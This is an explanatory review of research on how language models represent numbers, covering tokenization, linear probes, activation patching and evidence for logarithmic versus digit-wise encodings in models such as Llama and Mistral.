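# Linear encoding of numbers in large language models, and how models do arithmetic

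## What it means for a model to hold a number linearly

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns arithmetic mostly by being trained to make these predictions. The model gets from a question to an answer through long lists of numbers called activations, so a quantity such as 5678 must be reflected somewhere in them. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) found in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that, in the Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, a weighted sum of the activations recovers much of the information about a number's size. Saying that a model holds a number "linearly" can mean several things, which need different evidence. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a model receives as input, where its activations are and what researchers do to them.

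### How a number enters the model

A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build this vocabulary by byte pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*, the procedure starts with single characters, counts neighbouring pairs in a large body of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The result is haphazard for numbers, so 710 may get its own token even if 711 does not.

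Many developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting numbers into tokens. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, split every number into digits, so 5678 becomes 5, 6, 7 and 8. Its successor, Llama 3, has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, which is why Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose it for *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. Llama 3 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. In an example from the blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), 2164 becomes 216 and 4. By the same rule, 5678 becomes 567 and 8.

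When a tokenizer cuts numbers from the left, the value a token stands for depends on how many digits follow it. The token 567 stands for 5670 in 5678, for 56,700 in 56789 and for 567,000 in 567890. *IGC* (2025), a paper about attaching a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, treats this dependence on length as a main obstacle. Singh and Strouse had already measured its effect on accuracy in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also cut numbers from the left. They gave the models sums of two numbers of seven to nine digits, then the same sums with commas, which force the cuts to fall from the right. GPT-3.5 went from 75.6% correct to 97.8%, and GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well for GPT-3.5, so the familiarity of commas does not explain the gain. Both models are long superseded, but an effect this large is a reason to be careful when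 comparing results across tokenizers.

The tokenizer also determines what the model must compute at each step. Given 347+231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one step, whereas a model with single-digit tokens produces the 5 first and can work out the other digits later. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model learn different tasks. Many experiments therefore use only sums in which both operands (the numbers being added) and the answer are single tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that numbers are single tokens up to 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept operands below 100 so that every answer would be a single token in all three models. This restriction makes the experiments cleaner, but findings about 36+59 may not hold for 5678+1234.

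### From tokens to an answer

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of fixed length. In the largest Llama 3 model it has 16,384 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The usual way of describing what happens next goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it in full. At each token position runs a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. One layer does this:

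h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the vector before the layer, a is what the attention heads add to it, and m is what the feed-forward block then adds, computed from h + a.

An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, averages their vectors with those weights, passes the result through a fixed matrix and adds it to the current position's vector. Only attention moves information between positions. In "36+59=", for example, it is how anything the model has worked out at 36 reaches the "=".

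The feed-forward block has thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a non-linear function to it, multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the stream. The non-linear function matters for arithmetic because it allows thresholds, such as "the sum is above 90", that a weighted sum alone cannot produce.

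After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each score, or logit, is a weighted sum of the entries of the final vector, with a separate set of weights for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. After "36+59=", Llama 3 scores the token for 95 along with those for 94, 96 and some 128,000 others. The last step of any calculation in such a model is therefore a set of linear readouts, one for each possible answer.

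### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

A linear probe is a readout of the same kind that the researcher supplies. It predicts a quantity y from an activation vector h by

ŷ = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To fit the probe, one runs the model on many prompts, records h at a chosen layer and position, pairs each h with the known y, and finds the weights w and constant b that minimise the sum of squared errors. With thousands of weights, the probe can fit noise, so Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ|w|². The second term penalises large weights. They then scored the probe on held-out prompts. Because their numbers ranged from two to ten digits, they used log₂ n rather than n as y for numerical stability. A good fit to log₂ n does not settle which scale the model itself has.

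The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

with ȳ the average of y. It measures the share of the variation in y that the probe accounts for. A probe that always predicts the average gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and on new data a bad one can fall below 0.

A probe can have an R² near 1 over a wide range of numbers without recovering the last digit at all. For example, the integers from 0 to 999 have a variance of about 83,333. A probe with a typical error of 10 has a squared error of about 100, which gives an R² of 0.9988. Yet if the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the probe's output gives the right integer only about one time in 25.

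A probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Zhu and colleagues concede that probing evidence is only correlational, and turn to experiments that change the activations.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, the sum 5678+1234, and it answered 6912. They then recorded its activations on 9999+1234 and reran the first sum, replacing the layer 8 vector at the digit 5 with the one recorded at the first 9. The answer became 10912, which is 9678+1234. Doing the same at the digit 8 gave 6913, which is 5679+1234.

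An experiment like this locates information the model uses at a given layer and position. It cannot show the form of that information, because it swaps the entire vector, including any linear, circular or other structure in it. To test a specific form, Kantamneni and Tegmark fit a formula to the activations, replace the real vector for a number with the one the formula predicts, and measure how far the logit of the correct answer recovers. If a formula with a few terms does nearly as well as the real vector, those terms contain most of the information the calculation needs.

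Steering adds a chosen vector instead of replacing one:

h′ = h + αd

where d is a direction and α sets how far to push. Zhu and colleagues took d from their probe, as w divided by its length, and set α to 2. Suppose Mistral 7B is about to answer 6912. They add αd at the last position and count a success if the model now gives a larger number. By that standard 6913 and 9000 are equally good. A stricter test would fix in advance how large the change should be.

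### Three claims in one word

In 1976, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" referred to the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). It now covers much more. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it is a family of claims. For numbers, it helps to name three of these claims.

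1. *Readable*: some weighted sum of the activations yields n. This is what a probe tests.
2. *Straight*: the vectors for successive numbers lie on a line at even steps, h(n) = h₀ + n·v, so that going from 7 to 8 is the same move as going from 700 to 701. The direction v is then a value code. If the position depends on log n instead, the points still lie on a line, but the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200, and v is a log code.
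3. *Steerable*: adding a multiple of v changes the model's answer by the corresponding amount.

If only the number varied in the activations, a straight encoding would also be readable, using any w such that w·v = 1. It might still not be steerable, because later layers might not use that direction.

Even where all three hold, the probe's weights can differ from the direction in which the activation moves as the number changes. Suppose an activation has two entries, (n + c, c), where c is something unrelated to n, such as the position in the sentence. The weights (1, −1) recover n exactly, but when n goes up by one, the activation moves by (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, would in this case change c as well. Yao and colleagues point out that, in general, the weights and the movement transform by different rules under a change of coordinates, so they are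 different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as arrays of the same length.

The gap between readable and straight is easiest to see on a circle. Place each number n at the point

(x, y) = (cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10)

Zero is at (1, 0) and each following number is 36 degrees further around the circle, so 5 is opposite 0 and 10 lands on 0 again. This circle code keeps only the last digit of n. A part of a representation that repeats every T numbers is called a periodic component; here T = 10.

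No line passes through these points in order, but weighted sums of x and y can still extract a good deal of information about the digit. The sum 0.31x + 0.95y is positive for the digits 0 to 4 and negative for 5 to 9. Ten sums, one for each candidate digit d, can identify the digit exactly. With weights cos 2πd/10 and sin 2πd/10, the sum for digit n equals cos(2π(n−d)/10), which is highest when d = n. The model makes the same kind of comparison when it scores tokens at its final step. A single weighted sum cannot return the digit as a quantity here. The best fit, 4.5 − x − 3.08y, gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, even though its R² is 0.63.

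If we add a third entry and store n as (n, cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10), the points form a helix. The weights (1, 0, 0) read n with an R² of exactly 1, even though the points don't lie on a line. Steering from 36 by adding (1, 0, 0) changes the first entry to 37, but the other two still mark a last digit of 6. No number has this combination of entries, so only an experiment can show what a model would answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit similar helices, with several circles around one line, to number activations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

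Whether a circle refutes the linear hypothesis depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. Lee and colleagues count circles and helices as counterexamples because the strong version requires every feature to lie along a single direction. Yao and colleagues see no conflict because a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, which is a linear object. For arithmetic, this classification matters less than the fact that a probe's high R² doesn't show whether the numbers lie on a line or a helix.

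### Column addition, for comparison

People who add on paper don't use the overall size of the numbers. They line the numbers up on the right and add one column at a time, moving left. If a column has digits a and b, and the previous column carried c, they write the last digit of a + b + c and carry 1 if the sum is 10 or more. To add 5678 and 1234, they start with 8+4 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. Next, 7+3+1 = 11, so they write 1 and carry 1. Then 6+2+1 = 9 and 5+1 = 6, which gives 6912. They only need to know the one hundred digit sums and the carry rule, and the method is exact for numbers of any length.

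Column addition suits a language model badly for two reasons. First, carries move from right to left, but the model writes from left to right. The first digit it writes can depend on the last digit of an operand, since 4999+5000 is 9999 and 4999+5001 is 10000. Second, the columns have to line up. Three-digit tokens line up if numbers are split from the right, and *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) explains that each token then acts as a single digit in base 1000. To add 44505 and 9416, one adds 505 and 416 to get 921, then 44 and 9 to get 53, which gives 53921. The table of digit sums grows from a hundred entries to a million. Llama 3, however, splits numbers from the left, into 445 and 05, and 941 and 6, so its tokens do not form columns.

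A model that added this way would need a digit code, a representation that stores each decimal digit separately, and a component that passes on the carry. A slide rule has neither and adds lengths instead.

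## Reading a number's value with a linear probe

To calculate the way a slide rule does, a model would need a quantity in its activations that grows with the size of the number. Researchers were finding such quantities before large language models became common. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words. GloVe, one of the methods they tested, derives each word's vector from the words that tend to occur near it, without being given any explicit information that 71 is larger than 70.

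Wallace and colleagues fitted a probe on a random 80% of the integers in a given range and tested it on the rest. On the integers from 0 to 999, a linear probe had a root mean squared error of 23 for GloVe and 64 for BERT, an early transformer model. These integers have a variance of about 83,333, so the errors correspond to an R² of roughly 0.99 and 0.95. Random vectors gave an error of 275, hardly better than always guessing the average. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) later found that in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, numerals and number words form separate clusters, but their values rise along the same direction.

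A probe can recover a number's value from its spelling alone, which is a reason for caution about all such results. As a baseline in their 2019 work, Wallace and colleagues built a small network that reads a number character by character, and left its weights at their random starting values. With a more flexible probe on top, the typical error on numbers from 0 to 999 was 9.7, compared with 13.8 for GloVe and 29 for BERT. The network had learned nothing about numbers, but its output still depended on which digit was in which place, and that determines the value.

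The probes also failed outside the range they were fitted on, so they had not found a number line that continued past it. Wallace and colleagues fitted them on integers between −500 and 500, then tested them on numbers from −2000 to 2000. With vectors from word2vec, a method similar to GloVe, the predictions mostly fell as the numbers rose. With BERT, they stayed near the largest number in the fitting range.

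### The experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral

Zhu and colleagues extended the question from word vectors to the activations of models that can add. They wrote 9,000 prompts of the form "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each operand length from 2 to 10 digits. They ran these through Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B without further training. They used 80% of the prompts to fit the probes, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

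All three models read numbers one digit at a time, so the whole of an operand can first be present at its last digit. For each layer, Zhu and colleagues fitted one probe for each of the two operands at its last digit, and another for the model's own answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of it. All three probes were ridge regressions that predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number, with λ = 0.1.

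R² was high for both operands in every layer. It was lower for the answer but still high, even though the Llama 2 models get many of the longer sums wrong. In those cases, the probe recovers the wrong answer that the model is about to give. Subtraction prompts produced similar curves. Zhu and colleagues left out multiplication because the models solved about 0% of the five-digit problems correctly.

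The readings were much less accurate as estimates of particular numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that, in every layer, the probe came within 1% of the true value in fewer than half the cases. For 5678, within 1% means from 5622 to 5734. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), counted only exact matches, and the probe was exactly right in fewer than 5% of cases in every layer.

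The paper's title became bolder with each version, from "Understand Numbers, at Least Partially" to "Know the Value of Numbers", and then to "Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly" in the version published at a 2025 conference. The probing method stayed the same. The main new support for the bolder title came from experiments that change the activations and from a more lenient measure of the probe's accuracy.

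Zhu and colleagues found that the probe's predictions vary by layer in Llama 2 7B. In layer 0, the first block after the token vectors, the probe predicts much the same value for all numbers of the same length, whatever their digits. By layer 10 the predictions lie close to the true values, but in layer 30, near the end, they scatter again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

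That conjecture is about how a model takes in an operand, not how it estimates a sum. The bands could also appear without later layers refining an early estimate, if the probe can simply read easier-to-compute properties in earlier layers. In layer 0, the last digit has had only one round of attention to the digits before it, and counting the digits may take less computation than weighting each one by its place.

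The scatter in late layers depends on the model. In the version of their paper that added Mistral, Zhu and colleagues report that Mistral 7B keeps its precision in deep layers, while both Llama 2 models lose some and Llama 2 13B has no advantage over Llama 2 7B. They infer that model family matters more than size, and that models that encode numbers better are also better at mathematics. Three models from two families are weak evidence for either claim.

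Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes at every token position in Llama 2 7B. Once an operand has appeared, a probe can read it at any later position, though less accurately at the last token. Their intervention experiments suggest that the information has no effect on the answer at most of these positions.

### What the comparison with a non-linear probe can show

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the encoding is linear by comparing their probe with a small neural network. This network had a hidden layer of 256 units, so it could have picked up curved structure that a weighted sum would miss. It did no better than the linear probe and often did slightly worse. They took this as proof that the models encode numbers linearly, "or at least near-linearly".

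The network's worse performance is only weak evidence that the encoding is linear, because the network may have had too little data. Llama 2 7B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so the network had to fit about a million weights from 7,200 prompts. Even a fair comparison would show only that a linear probe can read the value, which would also be true if the model encoded numbers as a helix.

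An early version of the paper also claims that there are no special "math dimensions". From about the second or third layer onwards, the probe's weights are all small and average close to zero, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that information about numbers is spread evenly over the activation vector. But if several entries carry the same information, the penalty in ridge regression makes the probe divide its weight among them. The even spread of weights therefore comes partly from the method, and one would have to remove entries and refit the probe to find out how concentrated the information is.

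### How far the digit count alone would go

A simpler problem with the high R² comes from the choice of numbers. A ten-digit number is about a hundred million times as large as a two-digit one. On a logarithmic scale, most of the variation in a set that includes both comes from how many digits the numbers have, and very little comes from which digits they contain.

The appendix of Zhu and colleagues' paper gives enough information to calculate how much, though they do not do so themselves. They drew 1,000 problems for each operand length from 2 to 10 digits, with both operands the same length. For lengths up to four digits, they sampled from a list of all combinations, and for longer ones they drew both numbers at random. The calculation below assumes "at random" means uniformly.

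Write a number with L digits as x = u · 10^(L−1), where u lies between 1 and 10. For 5678, L is 4 and u is 5.678. Then

log₁₀ x = (L − 1) + log₁₀ u

The first term depends only on the length. L takes nine equally common values, so its variance is (9² − 1)/12 = 6.67. For the second term, the average of log₁₀ u is 0.677 and the average of its square is 0.523, which gives a variance of about 0.065. A probe that used the digit count and nothing else would therefore reach

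R² = 6.67 / (6.67 + 0.065) = 0.99

Changing the base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it multiplies both variances by the same factor. Such a probe would return about 4750 for every four-digit number, including 1000 and 9999.

The operands' digit count predicts the model's answer even better, because adding two numbers evens out some of the variation. If all the answers were correct, digit count alone would predict the logarithm of the sum with an R² of 0.996.

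The same arithmetic shows what it would take for a probe to do better. Suppose it also recovers the first digit, or the first two, and guesses near the middle of the range that remains:

| What the probe recovers | R², lengths 2 to 10 mixed | R², one length only | Readings within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit count | 0.990 | 0 | about 1% |
| Digit count and first digit | 0.9998 | 0.98 | about 11% |
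| Digit count and first two digits | 0.999998 | 0.9998 | over 80% |

On the mixed set, R² is at least 0.99 in all three rows, so they would look the same on a plot from 0 to 1, but the share of readings within 1% differs clearly among them. For the probes on Llama 2 and Mistral, that share stayed below 50% in every layer, which means they recovered less from the activations than the first two digits would provide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the typical error was above 1.5%, or more than 80 for a number like 5678.

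This problem appears in practice at layer 0, where R² is already high but the predictions form flat bands by length. The same caution applies to the persistence at later tokens. On the base-2 scale, the mean squared error would be about 74 without any information about the number, and 0.72 with the digit count alone. Most of the contrast between positions before and after an operand could therefore come from the operand's length.

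### Evidence for more than the length

Zhu and colleagues ran a control that is close to a digit-count baseline, although they used it to test whether a probe with thousands of weights was extracting values the model does not encode. For each prompt, they generated a random number c with as many digits as the two operands and fitted probes for c as well. The model never receives c, so the activations could contain no information about it except its number of digits.

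The error was consistently smaller for the operands than for c. This is better evidence for a value code than any of the high R² figures, because it shows that a linear probe can recover something about an operand beyond its digit count. Before the second operand appears, the probe for it did about as badly as the probe for c. This is expected, because the only information available about the second operand at that point is its length, which can be inferred from the first.

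A second experiment in the appendix avoids the problem because it uses only eight-digit operands. At each digit, Zhu and colleagues probed for the value of the number up to that point, such as 12 at the digit 2 of 12345678 and 123 at the digit 3. These partial numbers all have the same length at a given position, so if the probes were fitted only to these problems, as the description suggests, the digit count could not help them. R² held steady from the first digit to the last, while the share of readings within 1% fell.

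The last column of the table helps explain how both can be true. For numbers of a fixed length, the first digit alone is enough for an R² of 0.98, but estimating a value within 1% usually requires at least the second digit too. At the end of an eight-digit number, those two digits are seven and six tokens back, and the model must have carried them forward with some precision. Mistral 7B lost less accuracy in doing this than the Llama 2 models did.

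Zhu and colleagues also used the probes to read both operands in a separate set of 10,000 eight-digit sums, which were difficult for all three models, and added the two readings. These totals were never exact, but they were fairly close to the right answer, whereas some of the models' written answers were far off. The exception was the late layers of the Llama 2 models, where the totals could also be badly wrong. A model that writes an answer digit by digit can leave out a digit, which makes the answer wrong by a factor of about ten. Adding two approximate values rarely produces an error that large. The activations thus contained a usable estimate of the sum's size even when the model's written answer did not match it.

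For these three models, the probes recover an estimate of each operand that is more precise than its digit count but less precise than its first two digits. The activations may still contain the full number in a form that a single weighted sum cannot extract. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Their probes, built for periodic structure, recover the exact integer almost perfectly from the token vectors of most models they tried.

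### Commercial embedding models

Companies also sell embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find texts with similar vectors. Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues tested seven of these models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2025). They worry particularly about scientific searches, where a climate scientist looking for a concentration of 2.847 × 10⁻⁹ might get 2.847 × 10⁻⁶ as a close match because most of the characters are the same.

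Davies and colleagues used up to 500 random numbers per test, in three kinds of set: decimals between 0 and 1, decimals between −1 and 1, and positive and negative integers with up to 20 digits. They varied the number of decimal places from 1 to 20. They fitted a linear probe to each set and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most and the share of the total variance along it. This share should be 100% if only the number changes from text to text and the encoding is a straight line.

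On positive decimals, the linear probe had an R² of at least 0.95 for all seven models, but the first principal component accounted for only 3% to 36% of the variance. In the terms introduced earlier, the numbers are readable from these vectors but far from straight. The conference version, *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026), gives the general figure as under 40%, but this holds only for positive decimals. With negative numbers included, Voyage's models exceed 40%, and one reaches 55%.

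A probe with an R² of 0.95 is less accurate than it seems. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, knowing only the first decimal place would give an R² of 0.99. At 0.95, the typical error is about 0.065, so a reading for 0.50 could easily come out as 0.44 or 0.56. The perfect scores for numbers with one decimal place don't mean much either, because there are only eleven such numbers from 0 to 1. The best model, voyage-3-large, kept an R² of 1.00 (to two decimals) however many decimal places the numbers had. Scores for OpenAI's and Google's models fell as the numbers got longer, even though the extra digits barely change a number's value.

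Negative numbers made the readings worse for most models. The R² for Google's gemini-embedding-001 fell as low as 0.48 on integers of mixed sign. A probe that recovered only the sign would score 0.75 if the integers were spread evenly over the range. Davies and colleagues also found that, on mixed-sign integers, the first principal component mainly separates positive from negative numbers, while later components capture the size. On mixed-sign decimals, the first component predicted the value with an R² of 0.69 to 0.80 in the OpenAI and Voyage models, about what the sign alone would give.

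A low share of variance in the first component rules out a plain number line, but the remaining variance can still depend on the number. Davies and colleagues call that remainder noise and say that most of the vector has nothing to do with the number, which the measurements don't support. Suppose a vector has one entry proportional to n, scaled to a variance of 1, plus two circles of radius 1 that repeat every 10 and every 100 numbers. Each circle also contributes a variance of 1, so the line accounts for only a third of the total, even though n determines every entry exactly. A low share therefore doesn't distinguish an untidy encoding from one that stores the number's size along one direction and its last digits along others.

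## Whether the scale is even, logarithmic or digit by digit

The probes on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B don't show whether the models space numbers evenly, space them by their logarithms or store each digit separately, because a probe can recover a number's approximate size in all three cases. Distances between activation vectors are more informative, because which numbers are close together depends on how the model represents them.

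### Five pairs of numbers

Under a value code, 10 is as far from 20 as 110 is from 120. Under a log code, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, because both steps double the number. The distance from 110 to 120 is only about an eighth of that. Under a digit code, 199 is nearer to 109 than to 200, because it shares two digits with 109 and none with 200.

| Pair | Value code: difference | Log code: difference in ln n | Digit code: digits that differ |
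|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 110 and 120 | 10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 199 and 109 | 90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 3 |

A digit code makes the first three pairs equally far apart, so it passes the tests for both a value code and a log code. Only the pairs with 199 distinguish it from those codes, and they do so even if each digit lies on a circle of radius 1, where 9 and 0 are neighbours. One step around this circle is a distance of 0.62, so 199 is 0.62 from 109 and 1.07 from 200.

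### Evidence for a compressed scale

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a logarithmic scale in six open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model three examples of copying a number, such as "57=57", followed by a new number and "=". They recorded the activations at the last "=" and kept only the cases where the model copied the number correctly.

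AlQuabeh and colleagues used numbers in groups: 1 to 20, then 40 numbers around 100, 40 around 1000, and so on. They used principal component analysis to give each number a position along the direction of greatest variation. They then used a rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when the order is perfect, to measure how well these positions preserved the order of the numbers. They also fitted a factor β by which the gap between one group and the next grows. Since the numbers in each group are about ten times as large as those in the group before, an even scale would give β = 10. A logarithmic scale has equal gaps and gives β = 1, and a value below 1 means stronger compression than a logarithmic scale.

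| Model | Order ρ, numbers | Growth of gaps β, numbers | Order ρ, letter strings | Growth of gaps β, letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

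All six values of β for numbers are far below 10, so the numbers are not evenly spaced along the main direction of variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, β means little because the numbers are barely in order.

A model that encoded only a number's digit count would also produce β = 1, because the groups are centred around powers of ten and each is about one digit longer than the last. The analysis doesn't compare the step from 10 to 20 with the step from 100 to 200. To test whether length mattered, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings that take up as many tokens as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings gave almost the same result as the numbers, so length could explain most of the effect there. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large, the letter strings were much less well ordered, which makes length a less likely explanation.

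The compression also depends on how one chooses the direction. AlQuabeh and colleagues tried partial least squares, which finds a direction that tracks n, and β rose in every model, to 2.62 in Llama 2 7B and to about 15 in Mistral 7B, though with a large uncertainty. They trust the principal components more, because a method fitted to n can stretch the spacing. This is a fair reason to prefer principal components for describing where most of the variation lies, but the activations evidently also contain directions along which the numbers are more evenly spaced, and the model could use those instead.

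They also asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities, and found a β of 0.50 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is weak support for a log code, because log n is almost a straight line between, for example, 1500 and 2000. With a log code, groups that cover equal spans of years would be almost evenly spaced. Either something else compresses the recent years, or the recent groups cover fewer years.

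*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tests this more directly by measuring the distances between whole activation vectors. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 in five short sentences, averaged the vectors for each number, and tested how well differences in n and in log n predicted the distances between all 325 pairs. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, differences in log n accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for differences in n. The log scale also fit better in all 16 of the later layers of both Llama and Mistral 7B Instruct. In an exploratory run on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the log scale again fit better than the linear one, though the fit was looser.

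Cacioli's numbers include 10, 20, 100 and 200, so this is real evidence against even spacing. It is much weaker evidence about digits, because nearly all his numbers above 10 are round, and none of them is 109, 110, 120 or 199. His control for digits uses how many digits a number has but not their values. He planned to look for periodic components only if the other fits were poor. They weren't, so he never ran that analysis, and his statement that there was no evidence of periodic encoding has little support.

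Zhu and colleagues used probes that predicted log₂ n, so they did not find that a linear target works better than a logarithmic one. Cacioli attributes that finding to them and presents his result as resolving a dispute over it. He is right that a log scale looks nearly straight over a short range, but it curves noticeably over a wider one. If log n were all that a model stored, the best linear probe for n would reach an R² of about 0.93 on the numbers from 100 to 999, and about 0.75 on those from 1 to 1000.

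### How far the parallel with people goes

AlQuabeh and colleagues compare the models' scale to the logarithmic "mental number line" that psychologists have proposed for people. But how people space numbers depends on their age and the task. The blog post *mental number lines* quotes research in which second-grade children placed numbers from 0 to 1000 on a line roughly by their logarithms, but placed numbers up to 100 more evenly. Adults spaced the numbers evenly all the way to 1000. AlQuabeh and colleagues note that adults still space numbers logarithmically when they estimate or deal with large numbers.

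A commenter on the blog post argues that a child who had no feeling for large numbers and went by the number of digits would also place them roughly logarithmically. The same problem affects the models. Ruling it out would require comparing numbers of the same length, for both children and models.

People's estimates also become less precise as numbers grow, with a typical error that is roughly a fixed percentage of the number. In a second paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli tested whether models share this property by measuring how much a number's activation vector varied across his five sentences. A spread that grew in proportion to n would have an exponent of 1. The exponents for whole vectors were between −0.03 and −0.05, and those along the main number direction were −0.19 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and −0.21 in Mistral 7B Instruct, so the spread shrank as numbers grew.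 Cacioli concludes that the models share the human scale but that their noise follows the opposite pattern.

On a logarithmic scale, a fixed error in log n is a fixed percentage error in n, so the exponent that would match people is 0 (a constant spread), not 1. The exponents for whole vectors are close to 0. Along the number direction, the spread still doesn't match people's, since it is only about a quarter as large at 1000 as at 1. It is also doubtful that this spread corresponds to human noise, because it comes from changing the sentence, whereas a person's estimates vary even when the question stays the same.

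A simpler explanation for the models' scale may be that small numbers are much more common than large ones in their training text. A system that devotes more resolution to common values will separate 10 from 20 more clearly than 110 from 120. Cacioli found that the frequency of the integers up to 1000 in 500,000 web documents fell roughly as n^−0.77. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared nine base models trained on four collections of text and found that the scale was less compressed when large numbers were more common in the text. This is a correlation across only four collections. Training otherwise identical models on text with different number frequencies would be a stronger test.

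### Similarity judgments mix size and spelling

The digits 911 can be a quantity in one text and a label in another. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked how this kind of ambiguity affects which numbers a model treats as similar. They had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt did not specify the kind of similarity.

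They compared the ratings with two distances. The first is logarithmic:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

The first measure of distance between two positive numbers is 1 minus the smaller divided by the larger. It gives 0.5 for 10 and 20, and also for 100 and 200, but 0.08 for 110 and 120. The full formula adds a tiny constant to each number so that it also works for 0. The second measure is edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. By this measure, 199 is one edit from 109 and three from 200.

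Averaged over the six models, logarithmic distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced logarithmic distance with the plain difference |x − y|, the combined figure fell to 57%. These figures varied by model. In Llama 3.1 70B, logarithmic distance explained 78% and edit distance 11%, while in GPT-4o they explained 43% and 36%.

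When the prompt put each number inside int(), which marks an integer in many programming languages, the average share for edit distance fell to 16%. It rose to 31% with str(), which marks a string. Spelling still affected the ratings even when the prompt indicated that the numbers were integers.

Edit distance ignores place value, so it differs from distance under a digit code. Adding a 0 to the end of 12 gives 120, which is one edit away, but in a code with separate hundreds, tens and units, all three digits change, from 012 to 120. The ratings therefore show that the models respond to shared characters, but not that they store a digit for each place.

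Marjieh and colleagues fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its rating. The output of a probe for logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. The two distances correlate at only 0.27, so the probe's estimate of distance in size also contained some information about spelling. But these probes read the result of comparing two numbers, and the model may have mixed size and spelling only when it compared them.

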